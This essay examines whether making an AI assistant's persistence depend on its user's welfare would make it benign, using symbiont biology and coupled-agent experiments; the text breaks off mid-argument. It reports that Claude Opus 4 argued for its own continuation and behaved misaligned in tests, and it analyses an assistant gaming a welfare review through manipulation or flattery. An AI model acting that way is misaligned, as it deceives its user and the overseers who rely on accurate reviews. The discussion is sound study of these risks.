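# Does tying an AI system's persistence to its user's welfare make it benign?

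## What it means to tie an AI system's persistence to its user's welfare

Some proposals for making AI systems safe rely on shared fate, so that a system would persist, meaning continue in some form, only while its principal does well. The principal is the person the system acts for, usually its user. Supporters expect such a system to look after its user as a crew looks after its ship. Critics answer that parasites also depend on their hosts, and many harm them anyway.

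Suppose a company gives Ana a personal assistant that runs on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The assistant plans her week, answers her post, watches her spending and talks with her in the evenings. Every three months, a reviewer asks how Ana is doing. If she is doing well, the assistant keeps running for another three months. Otherwise, the company shuts it down and gives her a different one.

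The rule does not specify what exactly would end, what "doing well" means, or how the review is supposed to change the assistant's behaviour. People often conflate three mechanisms for this change, though they have little in common.

### Incentive, selection and internal coupling

The review acts as an incentive if the assistant values continuing, knows the rule and can plan around it. If it values another quarter at V, an action that raises its chance of renewal by Δp is worth Δp × V to it, and it has reason to take any action whose drawbacks matter less to it than that. Helping Ana sleep better raises the chance of renewal, and so does persuading the reviewer that she sleeps well. If both raise it by the same amount, they are worth the same under this calculation.

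All this assumes that the assistant cares whether it continues. Some systems behave as though they do. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence in fictional test scenarios, especially when its replacement would not share its values, and it resorted to misaligned behaviour when the scenario left no other option. But a staged threat of replacement differs from a routine renewal, and another system might be indifferent to both.

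Selection does not require such concern. Imagine 1,000 assistants, half of them version A and half version B. A's users pass 90 per cent of their reviews and B's users pass 80 per cent, and the company fills each vacant place by copying a randomly chosen survivor. The ratio of A to B should then grow by a factor of 9/8 every quarter. After five years, A should hold about 91 per cent of the places, even if no assistant knows that the reviews exist.

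This works only if the review distinguishes between the versions. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes this point with a model of competing AI lineages. A lineage that helps people uses resources to do so. If people then grow richer and support all lineages alike, its rivals gain just as much without using those resources, and the helpful lineage falls behind. So AI systems might depend completely on humans as a group without helpful ones spreading at all. The quarterly review avoids this problem only because each assistant's persistence depends on its own user's welfare.

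It is harder to say what a surviving version would be aiming at. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat an AI system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions, and ask which patterns gain influence when training and deployment select them by their results. Their rule of thumb is that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". A version of Ana's assistant might survive because it pursues her good. It might equally survive because it aims to pass the review, because staying in service helps it reach some distant goal, or because its assorted habits happen to suit her. While the reviews are accurate, nobody could tell from the results which of these was true. Selection can therefore produce a system for which the persistence rule is also an incentive, but it need not. Turner argued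 similarly in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward during training instills habits of computation in a system without thereby making it want reward.

The remaining mechanism, internal coupling, does without persistence altogether. The user's state enters the AI's own reward or internal state, so that her distress counts as its own. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built a very small example. Two simulated agents each have an energy level that is either high or low, and a high level drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step. Only one agent, the possessor, can reach food. At each step it eats the food or passes it to its partner. Its reward is any fall in its "drive", a number for its distance from the state it has to maintain, which works out at about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In the coupled version the drive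 becomes

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

so a hungry partner adds about 1.5 to the possessor's own drive. A well-fed possessor that passes food to a hungry partner removes that 1.5. In exchange it runs a one-in-ten risk of going hungry itself, an expected cost of about 0.3. Sharing pays.

The coupled agents learned to share and kept both parties alive for long stretches. Agents that could see their partner's hunger but were not coupled to it did not learn to share, and did no better than agents that could see nothing. An agent that was coupled to its partner but could not see it constantly handed over food, giving the partner more than it needed.

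The set-up bears directly on Ana's assistant because, in every version, the run ended for both agents if either stayed hungry for ten steps, so the possessor's persistence always depended on its partner's welfare. The uncoupled agents still did not share, because their reward came only from changes in drive. A possessor that eats at every step has a constant drive and collects zero reward however long it lives, so the end of the run did not reduce its total. Tying an agent's persistence to its partner's welfare gives it no incentive to help if it places no value on continuing.

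Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same contrast in an agent that plans by predicting its own internal state. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal switched the coupling off or shuffled the partner's signal. In the simplest task, the agent switched from eating the food to passing it only when the coupling strength reached about 0.91, and when energy ran down faster, coupling no longer guaranteed a rescue. In the basic form of these toy worlds, the simulator gives the agent its partner's true state, but nobody can give an AI system Ana's true state.

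### What persists, and what counts as doing well

When the company "ends" Ana's assistant, it might delete the weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). It might keep the weights but stop the service. Or it might keep running the same model for her but erase the persona (the character she knows, along with its memories of her).

A model's weights can persist after the service that runs them ends. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, but it retires the services that run them because the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) explains that the company then kept the model available to paying subscribers and gave it a place to publish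 essays, in part because many users loved its character. Under a policy like that, a quarterly review could threaten a service or a persona but never the weights. A model that serves millions of people also loses very little when one of them stops using it.

How much an AI has at stake depends on what it counts as survival. Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Eigenism* that survival is a matter of degree for a system that can be in many places at once. On this view, shutting down 999 of 1,000 identical copies loses almost nothing, but an update that keeps a system's skills and erases its private memories destroys the system and replaces it with another. An assistant that saw itself this way would have little reason to mind failing its first review, but would have a great deal to lose after five years of memories with Ana.

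"Doing well" is no easier to define. Ana's reported satisfaction is the easiest measure to collect, but it may conflict with her health and functioning. She can give every evening's conversation five stars while she stops seeing her friends. Her considered preferences, what she would want after thinking it over with the facts in front of her, can conflict with both, as when she chooses two exhausting years of night school. The reviewer will have to settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a satisfaction score or a renewed subscription, and whether any proxy is good enough is a separate problem.

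Whether the assistant makes Ana better off depends on what her life with it is compared to. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats humanity and AI as two bargaining parties and distinguishes two benchmarks that are easy to confuse. The first is how a party would fare without the other, and the second, which can be far lower, is how it would fare if dealings between them broke down. Suppose Ana's life was 6 out of 10 before the assistant, is 5 with it, and would be 3 if she lost it now. A reviewer who asks whether she would miss the assistant will renew it, even though she is worse off than if she had never had it. Her dependence is the gap between 6 and 3, which is how much worse off she would be after losing the assistant than if she had never had it.

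An AI system is benign if it leaves its user better off than she would be without it, by means she would accept if fully informed. Ana's assistant fails that test, whatever she says at the review. The company's rule tests only whether she is doing well, not whether the assistant made her better off or by what means, so the assistant can pass because she inherited money or fail because she fell ill.

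### Hosts and symbionts

Much of the argument over shared fate borrows from biology, and aphids illustrate most of the terms. Aphids live on plant sap, which lacks amino acids they need. Bacteria called *Buchnera* make those amino acids inside special cells in the aphid's body. An organism that lives in or on another is a symbiont, and the other organism is its host, so *Buchnera* is the symbiont and the aphid is the host. Their relationship is a mutualism because both benefit. In parasitism, one partner benefits while harming the other. Virulence is the harm a symbiont does to its host.

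A mother aphid passes *Buchnera* to her young, which is called vertical transmission. Horizontal transmission is transmission between hosts by any other route, as when a cold spreads through an office.

Biologists expect the route of transmission to matter because it determines what a symbiont loses when its host suffers. If an aphid dies without young, her *Buchnera* leave no descendants either, so a strain that weakens aphids tends to disappear with them. A cold virus that has already spread to another person loses little when its first host is too sick to leave bed. Gerardo and Hurst (2017), in *Q&A*, an introduction to the field, call vertical transmission the condition most likely to push a symbiosis towards mutualism. Biologists have tested that expectation in transmission experiments.

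It is a tendency with exceptions on both sides. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium common in insects, is passed on only by females, and it often kills the male embryos of infected mothers. Sons cannot transmit it, so their deaths do not block its spread to the next generation. The bobtail squid, by contrast, acquires its *Vibrio* bacteria afresh in each generation, and the two still appear to benefit each other. Gerardo and Hurst connect such cases with partner choice, the ability of one party to recognise and pick the other. They also warn, in a point that applies to Ana, that a host adapts to the microbes it carries, and removing them can then harm it even if they never benefited it.

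In this comparison, Ana is the host and the assistant is the symbiont. An assistant that can continue only through her is in roughly the same position as *Buchnera*. If the same version also gains new customers through advertising, it can spread horizontally too. The comparison is loose because Ana does not pass the assistant on to her children, and a company can redesign it overnight.

### Proposals for a symbiotic AI

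The hope that dependence will make machines benign dates back to at least 1863, when Samuel Butler wrote "Darwin Among the Machines", a half-joking letter to a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler supposed that "the machines will treat us kindly" because they depend on people as people depend on livestock. People also slaughter livestock, which makes the comparison less comforting, and Butler had to add that machines cannot eat us. He also saw that the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without human help, and he ended the letter with a call to destroy every machine.

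Informal versions of this idea circulate on web forums. In *Symbiotic self-alignment of AIs*, Spiritus Dei (2023) proposes filling training data with reminders that people build, program and power AI systems, expecting that the systems will then avoid harming the people they need. *Symbiosis as a solution to the Alignment Problem*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, proposes replacing alignment with symbiosis as the objective. *Integrating interdependence into AI alignment* argues that any agent with an accurate picture of the world will recognise that it depends on the systems around it. Other writers would tie an AI system's survival to humanity's, so that a system that turned on humanity would stop working. These posts illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it. Most of them also don't distinguish between humanity and a particular person. An AI system could need engineers and power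 stations and still treat one particular user badly.

Academic writers have developed the theme further. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) asks humans to change as well, and to design shared values jointly with superintelligent systems. Hendrycks offers the most exact proposal, a blend of internal coupling and persistence. An AI would judge outcomes by the sum

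S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

over every being i, where w(i) is that being's wellbeing (Hendrycks leaves open whether this means pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else) and c(i) is the share of the AI's own identity that the being carries. In a simplified version of the formula, all who hold a piece of information split the credit for it equally. A memory known only to Ana and her assistant counts half towards each. Once a third party learns it, Ana's portion falls to a third. Hendrycks concludes that long private histories with individual users would make AI systems safer, since a system that lost such a user would lose part of itself.

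The four main views differ on whether such a bond would protect Ana or trap her. On one view, shared fate makes partners helpful, as it seems to have done with *Buchnera*. On another, dependence on a host rewards whatever keeps the host attached, including manipulation and addiction. Some economists and biologists attribute good behaviour to partner choice and sanctions, which here mean Ana's freedom to pick another assistant and to penalise or drop a bad one. Some AI safety researchers would rather build an assistant that has no stake in continuing at all.

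## The view that shared fate makes partners helpful

Supporters of shared fate argue that if a strain of *Buchnera* reduces an aphid's young by a tenth, it reduces its own descendants by a tenth too, and milder strains in other aphids will outgrow it. A strain that gives the aphid more young gains descendants in the same proportion. Bibian and colleagues (2016) describe the resulting expectation that helpful inherited symbionts should spread to every host, and that harmful ones should die out wherever they have little chance of infecting other hosts.

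A small formula shows when that should happen. Count the new hosts that a symbiont gains from one infected host:

W = t × R + N

A strain's score is Rt + N, where R is the number of offspring the host leaves, t is the share of them that inherit the symbiont, and N is the number of unrelated hosts that catch it. Suppose a healthy host leaves 10 offspring and all of them inherit the symbiont. A harsher strain multiplies faster inside the host and reduces its offspring to 7. If no other host can catch the symbiont, the mild strain scores 10 and the harsh one 7. But if the harsh strain's faster growth also lets it infect 5 unrelated hosts, while the mild strain infects none, the harsh strain scores 12 and takes over. With only 2 such infections, it would score 9 and lose.

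So the argument can hold despite some infectious spread, as long as a symbiont that harms its host loses more descendants through the host's offspring than it gains through new infections. But the argument depends on reliable inheritance. If only half the offspring inherit the symbiont, it loses 1.5 descendants from the same harm instead of 3, and 2 new infections are enough for the harsh strain to outcompete the milder one.

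Biologists have given up an older version of the argument, which held that every parasite grows mild in time because a parasite that kills its host dies too. Ebert and Bull (2008) write that almost any level of virulence can evolve, depending on how harming the host helps and hurts the parasite. Their chapter opens with a warning from the biologist George Williams that selection "is not a mechanism that can anticipate possible extinction". Selection acts on differences between the strains that exist now. If a harsh strain and a mild one would both die out with the host population, that shared risk doesn't favour the mild one in the meantime. Lo and Zhao found the same problem with AI lineages that all depend on humanity at large. The serious form of the view therefore claims only that shared fate favours mildness when harmful variants lose more than their milder rivals do.

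### Experiments that open or close the infectious route

Biologists can test this by taking one symbiont and controlling how it spreads. The virus f1 is suitable because it infects the bacterium *Escherichia coli* without killing it. An infected cell grows more slowly but keeps dividing, and its daughter cells inherit the virus. The cell also releases new virus particles, which can infect other cells. An experimenter can block one of these two routes.

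Bull, Molineux and Rice (1991), in *Selection of Benevolence in a Host-Parasite System*, blocked the infectious route, so f1 could multiply only as fast as the cells that carried it. Kenkel and Bay (2018), summarising the result in *Exploring mechanisms that affect coral cooperation*, write that the viruses evolved lower virulence and lost the capacity to spread horizontally. Losing horizontal spread makes sense because making particles for export burdens the host cell, and this no longer benefits the virus when there are no new cells to infect.

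Few symbionts in nature spread only by inheritance, and few commercial products would. In *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999) therefore alternated the virus f1 between infection and inheritance. At fixed intervals it had to infect new hosts, and in between, the researchers prevented infection so that it could pass only from parent cell to daughter cell. These inheritance-only periods were eight times as long in one version of the experiment as in the other. The lines with the shorter periods, which had to infect new hosts more often, evolved to produce more virus and do more harm to their hosts.

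This result is more useful than the first for applying the idea, because it suggests that a symbiont doesn't have to depend entirely on its host for the host's losses to restrain it, though the restraint weakens as the symbiont spreads more by the other route. The result also supports the usual explanation, the trade-off hypothesis, which rests on two assumptions that *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* (2014) spells out: a parasite that multiplies more does more damage, and a host that carries more of it is more likely to infect others. Where both are true, parasites that are better at infecting new hosts also do more harm. The same paper found that vertical transmission selected for greater resistance in the host as well as reduced virulence in the virus, so part of the reduction in harm may come from the host.

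The virus f1 is an easy case in one respect, because it starts out as a burden on its host. Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, began with a symbiont that helps. Jellyfish, like corals, house algae that live by photosynthesis and feed their hosts. Most such algae reach each new host from the seawater, so by the reasoning above they should be parasites. In the laboratory, Sachs and Wilcox made algae from this partnership pass from parent to offspring in one treatment and spread by infection in the other.

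The infectious algae became more parasitic. They multiplied faster inside the jellyfish and dispersed from them at a higher rate than the inherited algae did, and their hosts grew less and reproduced less. But Sachs and Wilcox also found a trade-off between the harm the algae did and the algae's own reproductive success. They suggest that such trade-offs may keep infectious partnerships stable in nature, because an alga that harms its jellyfish too much reproduces less itself, even if it doesn't depend on that jellyfish's young.

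*Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (Herrera, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes the longest and most closely measured of the four experiments. Its subject was *Parachlamydia acanthamoebae*, a relative of the bacteria that cause chlamydia in people. It lives inside amoebae and alternates between two forms. One form multiplies within the host cell. The other cannot multiply, but it survives outside and infects new cells.

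That second form let the researchers control transmission. In the vertical regime, they let infected amoebae keep dividing, added no fresh ones, and removed the infectious particles that had leaked into the liquid every day. In the horizontal regime, they collected the infectious particles once a week, used them to infect fresh amoebae, and threw away all the old hosts. A symbiont in that regime lost nothing if it ruined its host by the end of the week. Both regimes started from the same population and ran for 14 months, or 525 symbiont generations in the vertical regime and 560 in the horizontal one.

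Herrera and colleagues then put symbionts from each regime into amoebae that had never carried any. This matters because hosts can adapt too, and a well-adapted host might make a harmful symbiont look mild. In these new hosts, the horizontal symbionts cut the net growth rate to about half that of uninfected amoebae. At that rate, infected amoebae would multiply only fourfold in the time uninfected ones multiplied sixteenfold. Amoebae with the vertical symbionts grew at a rate the researchers could not distinguish from that of uninfected amoebae.

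The harsh symbionts damaged their hosts but multiplied more than the mild, vertically transmitted ones. Six hours after infection they were twice as numerous in their hosts, and after 48 hours, when one cycle of infection is complete, each host cell had released significantly more of them. If the two strains competed where symbionts could spread only by inheritance, this advantage would not help the harsh strain. Its hosts would multiply only fourfold in the time the mild strain's hosts multiplied sixteenfold.

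The genetic results show how the shift could come about mostly through changes in how common existing variants were. The researchers found 1,436 variants that had already been present in the starting population. Of these, 1,161 became markedly more common in the horizontal population than in the vertical one, while only 134 became more common in the vertical population. Only 9 new variants appeared under horizontal transmission and 24 under vertical. Many of these were rare, and none was in a gene for a critical function. The transmission rule also affected the timing of gene activity. Between the free-floating stage and the second hour of infection, 1,025 genes changed their activity in the horizontal symbionts, compared with 137 in the vertical ones. The genes that became more active early on included those for a secretion system that chlamydiae use to inject proteins into host cells.

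### Harmless is less than helpful

Together, the experiments are good evidence that the route of transmission changes how much harm a symbiont does. The researchers imposed the route in each experiment, so the results can't be explained by mild symbionts happening to be the ones that pass from parent to young. The pattern holds across a virus, an alga and a bacterium, and in the Messenger experiment the harm varies with how much of each route the researchers imposed.

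The experiments make a weaker case that shared fate produces help. After 525 generations of depending on their hosts' growth, the vertical symbionts of Herrera and colleagues had neither measurably harmed nor measurably helped them. Ana's assistant would not count as benign if it merely did her no harm, since it has to leave her better off than she would be without it. The jellyfish algae did help their hosts, but they could already do so before the experiment started. Selection can favour a helpful variant only if one arises, and a bacterium with nothing to offer an amoeba may do best simply by not harming it. Supporters can fairly reply that AI systems differ because they have plenty to offer.

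Comparisons between wild species are also less consistent than the laboratory results. Kenkel and Bay cite a supporting example from Herre, who found that among nematode worms that parasitise fig wasps, species that rely more on vertical transmission do less harm. Their own study of reef corals had mixed results. They paired each of three species that inherit their algae with a close relative that acquires them from the sea. They measured cooperation as the share of the carbon fixed by the algae that ended up in the coral's own tissue, using radioactive carbon to track it. Two of the inheriting species, *Porites lobata* and *Galaxea acrhelia*, had the highest shares of all, but vertical transmission was not consistently associated with greater cooperation. It also did not prevent the algae from sharing less when the researchers warmed the water for two weeks.

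Six species are too few to settle much, and a study of living corals at one point in time cannot show directly how they evolved. Kenkel and Bay's explanation is still useful. The theory assumes that inheritance leaves each host with a single, genetically uniform population of symbionts. If several strains share a host, a strain that takes less leaves more for the others, and the strain that takes the most may make up the largest share of the next generation even though all of them are inherited. Corals with more diverse algae tended to show the larger drop in sharing under heat, though Kenkel and Bay ask for more work before anyone relies on this. The corresponding worry for Ana is that her assistant may be one of a dozen services that depend on her attention, so it gains nothing by leaving her evenings free for her friends if a video app fills them instead.

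Shared fate can do more than restrain rivals. National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends* describes an experiment in which Bull and Joel Sachs made f1 and a second virus, IKe, share the same bacteria. Sharing a host was bad for both at first. After 50 rounds, f1 produced 50 times as many copies of itself as before and IKe 1,000 times as many. The researchers also very often found both genomes packed inside one virus shell, which meant the former competitors had come close to merging into a single organism.

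Supporters see this as about the strongest possible demonstration that a shared future can remove a conflict of interest. But both partners are parasites, and those figures count viruses and don't measure how the bacterium fared. If an assistant's fate became tied to its maker's in the same way, the two might cooperate very well at Ana's expense.

Mildness of this kind also lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Ebert and Bull draw the evidence from vaccines. Before genetic engineering, the standard way to make a live vaccine was to grow a dangerous pathogen in laboratory culture until it had adapted to life there, which often made it grow less well in people and so become safe enough to use. But when the weakened polio virus in the oral vaccine can spread from person to person again, selection can restore its virulence, and it has caused several local epidemics. Virulence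 also typically rises in a species when experimenters transfer a parasite from one animal to the next by syringe. Anyone who relied on shared fate to keep an AI system benign would have to maintain the tie for as long as the system could change. In some models, vertical transmission fails to produce benign symbionts even while it lasts.

### Agents that share a partner's state

Selection works on populations over many rounds, but some researchers would rather build the tie into a single agent, which is the internal coupling introduced earlier. Yoshida and Man trace the idea to the primatologist Frans de Waal, who suggested that helpful behaviour can grow out of a link between an animal's own welfare and that of its companions. Their food-sharing task copies his experiments with capuchin monkeys, in which a monkey with food shares it through a mesh with a neighbour that has none.

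Their agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. The reward at each step is the fall in the agent's drive multiplied by a constant, β, that only sets the scale, so an agent that gets hungrier receives a negative reward. A coupled agent adds half its partner's drive to its own.

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of agent. The first neither saw nor shared its partner's state. The second only saw it, which they call cognitive empathy. The third only shared it, which they call affective empathy, and the fourth did both.

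A harder version of the food-sharing task puts the agents in a corridor with five positions. The partner is trapped at the left end and the food is at the right end. The other agent, the possessor, can feed itself in two actions by taking food and eating it. To feed its partner, it has to take food, carry it four steps, hand it over and walk four steps back, which takes ten actions. Each agent burns 0.003 units of energy per step and a meal restores 0.1, so a meal lasts about 33 steps. An agent's drive is the square of the distance between its energy level and the ideal level of zero. The run ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

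We can use those numbers to calculate how many points helping is worth. Suppose the partner's energy has fallen to −0.5. A meal raises it to −0.4, which reduces the partner's drive from 0.25 to 0.16. Half of that reduction, 0.045, counts towards the coupled possessor's own drive. Yoshida and Man set β at 100 in this task, so the possessor gains 4.5 points from the meal. If it starts at its ideal energy level and takes ten steps to deliver the food, it ends at −0.03 and loses 0.09 points. A coupled possessor therefore gains much more than it loses by helping, while an uncoupled one has only the small loss.

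The possessor still needs to know how its partner is doing, and in the more realistic trials the simulator no longer supplied the partner's state directly. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed formula computed from its internal state. The formula was the same for both agents. The possessor could therefore watch its own expression change with its own hunger, train a decoder to work backwards from one to the other, and then apply that decoder to its partner's expression. Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times and also tried decoders that they had left untrained. The average number of steps that both agents survived in the corridor came out as follows:

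| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes its partner only | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
| Coupled, without observing | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled and observing | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

The ranges in the table cover two ways of observing, through the raw or the decoded expression. The margins of error on the coupled runs are wide, about 370 to 800 steps either way, so the order among the coupled agents is uncertain, but the gap between them and the agents that only observed is clear.

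Possessors that could read their partner's hunger throughout the run did little to help. A partner that starts at its ideal energy level and never receives food reaches −1 after 333 steps. Runs with an observing possessor lasted about 350 steps before the partner starved.

The untrained decoders gave the possessor a scrambled reading of its partner, yet coupled agents that used them kept the pair alive for three to five times as long as observers did. Yoshida and Man did not expect this, and they call for further experiments to explain it. One possibility is that even a scrambled reading changes with the partner's energy, so an agent trying to lower the reading will often find that giving its partner food works. If so, the agent was acting to lower the reading, and its partner benefited because the scrambling happened to make food lower it.

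In a third task, both agents could roam an open field. At every step, each had a 1-in-2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. Coupled agents learned to rescue an immobilised partner by bringing it food, but uncoupled agents did not, even though either might need rescuing next.

A weight of 0.5 on the partner's drive was more than enough in these tasks, because helping took little from the helper. As a rough rule, a coupled agent helps when this weight exceeds its own loss from helping divided by its partner's gain. Calculated one step ahead, that ratio is about 0.1 in the original food-sharing task and about 0.01 in the corridor example above. Hamilton's rule in biology has the same form, with the relatedness of two animals in place of the weight.

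In Sanyal's one-step task, an agent can help its partner only by giving up food. The agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20, and the agent holds the only item of food. If it eats the food, they finish at 0.79 and 0.19. If it passes the food, they finish at 0.54 and 0.44. Giving lowers the agent's final energy by 0.25 units, exactly as much as it raises its partner's. The threshold for giving was therefore as high as 0.91, which means the agent has to weigh its partner's distress almost as heavily as its own.

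He also built a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard between them. The trade-off was better there. If the helper carried food across, it ended with 0.605 units instead of 0.745, and the partner ended with 0.27 instead of 0.02. When energy drained slowly, the helper began to help at a coupling of 0.25, the lowest nonzero setting he tried. At the strongest setting, 1.0, the helper's own losses rose sharply. When he made energy drain faster, the helper did not rescue the partner within the 18 steps available at any setting up to 1.0, so a tie of this sort can give an agent a reason to help without making it able to.

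In Sanyal's agent, a coupling of zero removes the only path by which the partner's state could affect any decision, so an agent that merely observes its partner must ignore what it observes. Sanyal does not take this negative result to show that observation could never support helping in a richer system. An AI that values Ana's good for other reasons might need only to see that she is unhappy in order to help her.

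### Shared survival and shared state

Ana's quarterly review ties her assistant's survival to her welfare, whereas coupling ties an agent's internal state to its partner's. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents let their partners starve and died with them, but their reward put no value on the run continuing, so a partner's death took away nothing they had learned to seek. Their behavior therefore doesn't show that shared survival fails to make agents helpful. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, concludes that agents need some motivation beyond keeping their own bodies in balance before they will help. That seems right for agents with this reward, but it doesn't follow for an agent that also values staying alive.

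A fair test of shared survival would need only a small change, giving the possessor a point for every step that the run continues. In the corridor, it would then earn about 333 points by ignoring its partner and perhaps several thousand by feeding it. It might not learn this, since a reward that arrives hundreds of steps after an action is hard to learn from, but it would have an incentive to help. Sanyal's experiments do not test shared survival either, because he designed them so that the partner's death would not end the helper's run, in order to rule out hidden incentives of this kind. Both sets of results are therefore good evidence about shared state but weak evidence about shared survival.

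The two ties would also reward different behaviour. Shared survival rewards an agent only for keeping its partner alive, while shared state rewards it for improving the partner's condition all the way up to the ideal level. Consider a partner that is barely alive, its energy hovering at −0.9 because it receives one meal every 33 steps. An agent that earns a point per step does as well with this partner as with a thriving one, so its only reason to raise the partner's energy is as insurance against mishap. A coupled agent gains from every additional meal until the partner's energy reaches zero, the ideal level. By the same arithmetic as before, it earns 8.5 points for raising the partner from −0.9 to −0.8, 4.5 for the meal at −0.5, and half a point for the last meal, from −0.1 to zero.

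Shared fate gives an agent less reason to help if the agent discounts future rewards. Yoshida and Man's agents discount the future by 1 per cent per step. At that rate, receiving a point per step forever is worth 100 points today, and a collapse 333 steps ahead reduces that value by only about 3.5 points. An agent motivated only by shared fate would therefore have little reason to act until its partner was close to failing. Discounting affects a coupled agent much less, because a large part of its reward for a meal arrives when the partner eats.

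In this division, the biological experiments concern survival and reproduction, since an amoeba's distress does not enter the internal state of its bacteria. But their tie is finely graded, so a vertical symbiont that reduces its host's growth by 5 or 10 per cent reduces its own by the same amount. The review in Ana's case records only whether she is doing well, so once she is safely above the threshold, further improvements do nothing for her assistant. Across thousands of users the tie becomes more graded, because better assistants help more people reach the threshold. Even then, the pressure is concentrated on people near it. Someone whose life is going very well, or so badly that no assistant could help them reach the threshold by the end of the quarter, would contribute almost nothing to the result.

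Supporters who take this seriously have reason to prefer a graded tie or a shared state. For example, a company could give an assistant a longer next term the better its user is doing. That would bring the arrangement closer to the one in the amoebae.

Shared state has a separate problem, because these models define welfare as staying near a fixed "ideal" level, as with body temperature, and count any departure from it as distress. Much of what people want doesn't fit that definition. If Ana goes to night school, an assistant coupled to her momentary distress will have a reason to talk her out of it every evening she is tired. Coupling it to her considered preferences would avoid this, but the assistant can't read those preferences from her facial expression.

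### What supporters infer for AI

In the strongest version of the shared-fate view, an assistant can continue only through the user it serves and has as little as possible to gain from other customers. Its losses grow with the user's. Where designers can manage it, how the user is doing should also count directly among the assistant's goals and outweigh the others. Under those conditions, versions that drain their users should disappear, and an individual assistant should have a reason to help that nobody has to spell out task by task. Supporters can point out that each part of this arrangement has worked somewhere, and that rules written in advance can't cover every situation in a user's life.

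The biological part of that case concerns what survives selection, so it doesn't cover a system that has yet to go through any. Ebert and Bull argue that evolutionary principles cannot predict how much harm a disease will do when it enters a new species, because the genes involved did not evolve in that host. Ana's first assistant would be in a similar position, since the persistence rule would have had no part in how well or badly its makers trained it.

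The artificial agents avoid this problem because they learn under the coupling itself. But in all of these worlds, the helper could change its partner's recorded state only by changing its real state. The possessor in the corridor could only move left, move right, take food, eat or pass, and none of these actions changed the formula that turned the partner's hunger into an expression. The partner was also passive, and couldn't be flattered or come to prefer an expression of contentment to a meal. The decoder depended on the assumption that both parties show their inner states in the same way. That assumption fails for Ana, because an assistant has no hunger or grief of its own from which to learn what hers look like.

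Suppose Yoshida and Man had given their possessor a sixth action that shifted the partner's expression from −0.5 to −0.4 without feeding it. The coupled drive would have fallen by the same 0.045 as with feeding, and the possessor would have received the same 4.5 points without walking down the corridor. It would have learned to use the action, and its partner would have starved while appearing increasingly well fed. An assistant that talks with Ana every evening has many similar actions. It can reassure her when she has good reason to worry, or steer the conversation towards whatever makes her sound cheerful by the time of the review.

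## The view that dependence on a host rewards manipulation and addiction

Critics of shared fate argue that living symbionts have had actions like these all along. A symbiont's persistence depends on particular events in its host's life, such as laying eggs that contain the symbiont or meeting the bird it has to infect next, and never on the host's welfare as a whole. Selection favours variants that bring those events about, and the rest of the host's life matters only where it affects them. By this reasoning, Ana's assistant would come to produce whatever the review records, and any benefit to her would be a side effect.

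Critics can accept the experiments with viruses and amoebae. A bacterium that can spread only when its amoeba divides depends on the amoeba's growth, and growth is nearly all that biologists mean by a single cell doing well. In animals with two sexes, long lives and nest-mates, the event a symbiont depends on can be much less closely tied to the host's welfare.

### Killing sons and sabotaging eggs

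Because *Wolbachia* passes only through females, R in the formula W = t × R + N should count only a host's daughters.

Suppose an infected mother lays ten eggs, five of each sex, and food is so short that only four sons and four daughters survive. If the bacterium kills all the sons as embryos, all five daughters have enough to eat and survive. The mother now has five surviving young instead of eight, but the bacterium has five carriers that can pass it on instead of four. A strain that kills sons will outcompete one that spares them, even if neither can infect an unrelated host. Biologists presume that the surviving sisters benefit in some way like this.

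*Effect of heritable symbionts on maternally-derived embryo transcripts* describes other symbionts that make their hosts produce daughters instead of sons. Some make genetic males develop as females. Others act in species whose males come from unfertilised eggs, and make those eggs develop into females.

The most common manipulation, cytoplasmic incompatibility, harms the offspring of females that lack the bacterium. Shropshire, Leigh and Bordenstein (2020), in *Symbiont-mediated cytoplasmic incompatibility*, explain that the bacterium alters an infected male's sperm. If that sperm fertilises an egg without the bacterium, the embryo's cells divide abnormally and it dies. If the egg carries the same strain, the embryo develops normally. In a population with only that strain, an infected female can therefore mate with any male without losing eggs this way, while an uninfected female loses eggs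 whenever she mates with an infected male.

One strain spread this way through the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* in California, covering more than 700 kilometres within a decade. *From Parasite to Mutualist* (Weeks, Turelli and colleagues, 2007) reports that it spread even though infected females laid 15 to 20 per cent fewer eggs in the laboratory. In the wild, when an infected male mated with an uninfected female, the eggs hatched at about 55 per cent of the normal rate.

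Those figures show how a harmful infection can spread. If 90 per cent of males carry the bacterium, an uninfected female who would otherwise have 100 young will average about 60. An infected female who lays a fifth fewer eggs will have 80. The infection spreads because infected females have more young than uninfected ones, even though every female would have had 100 without it.

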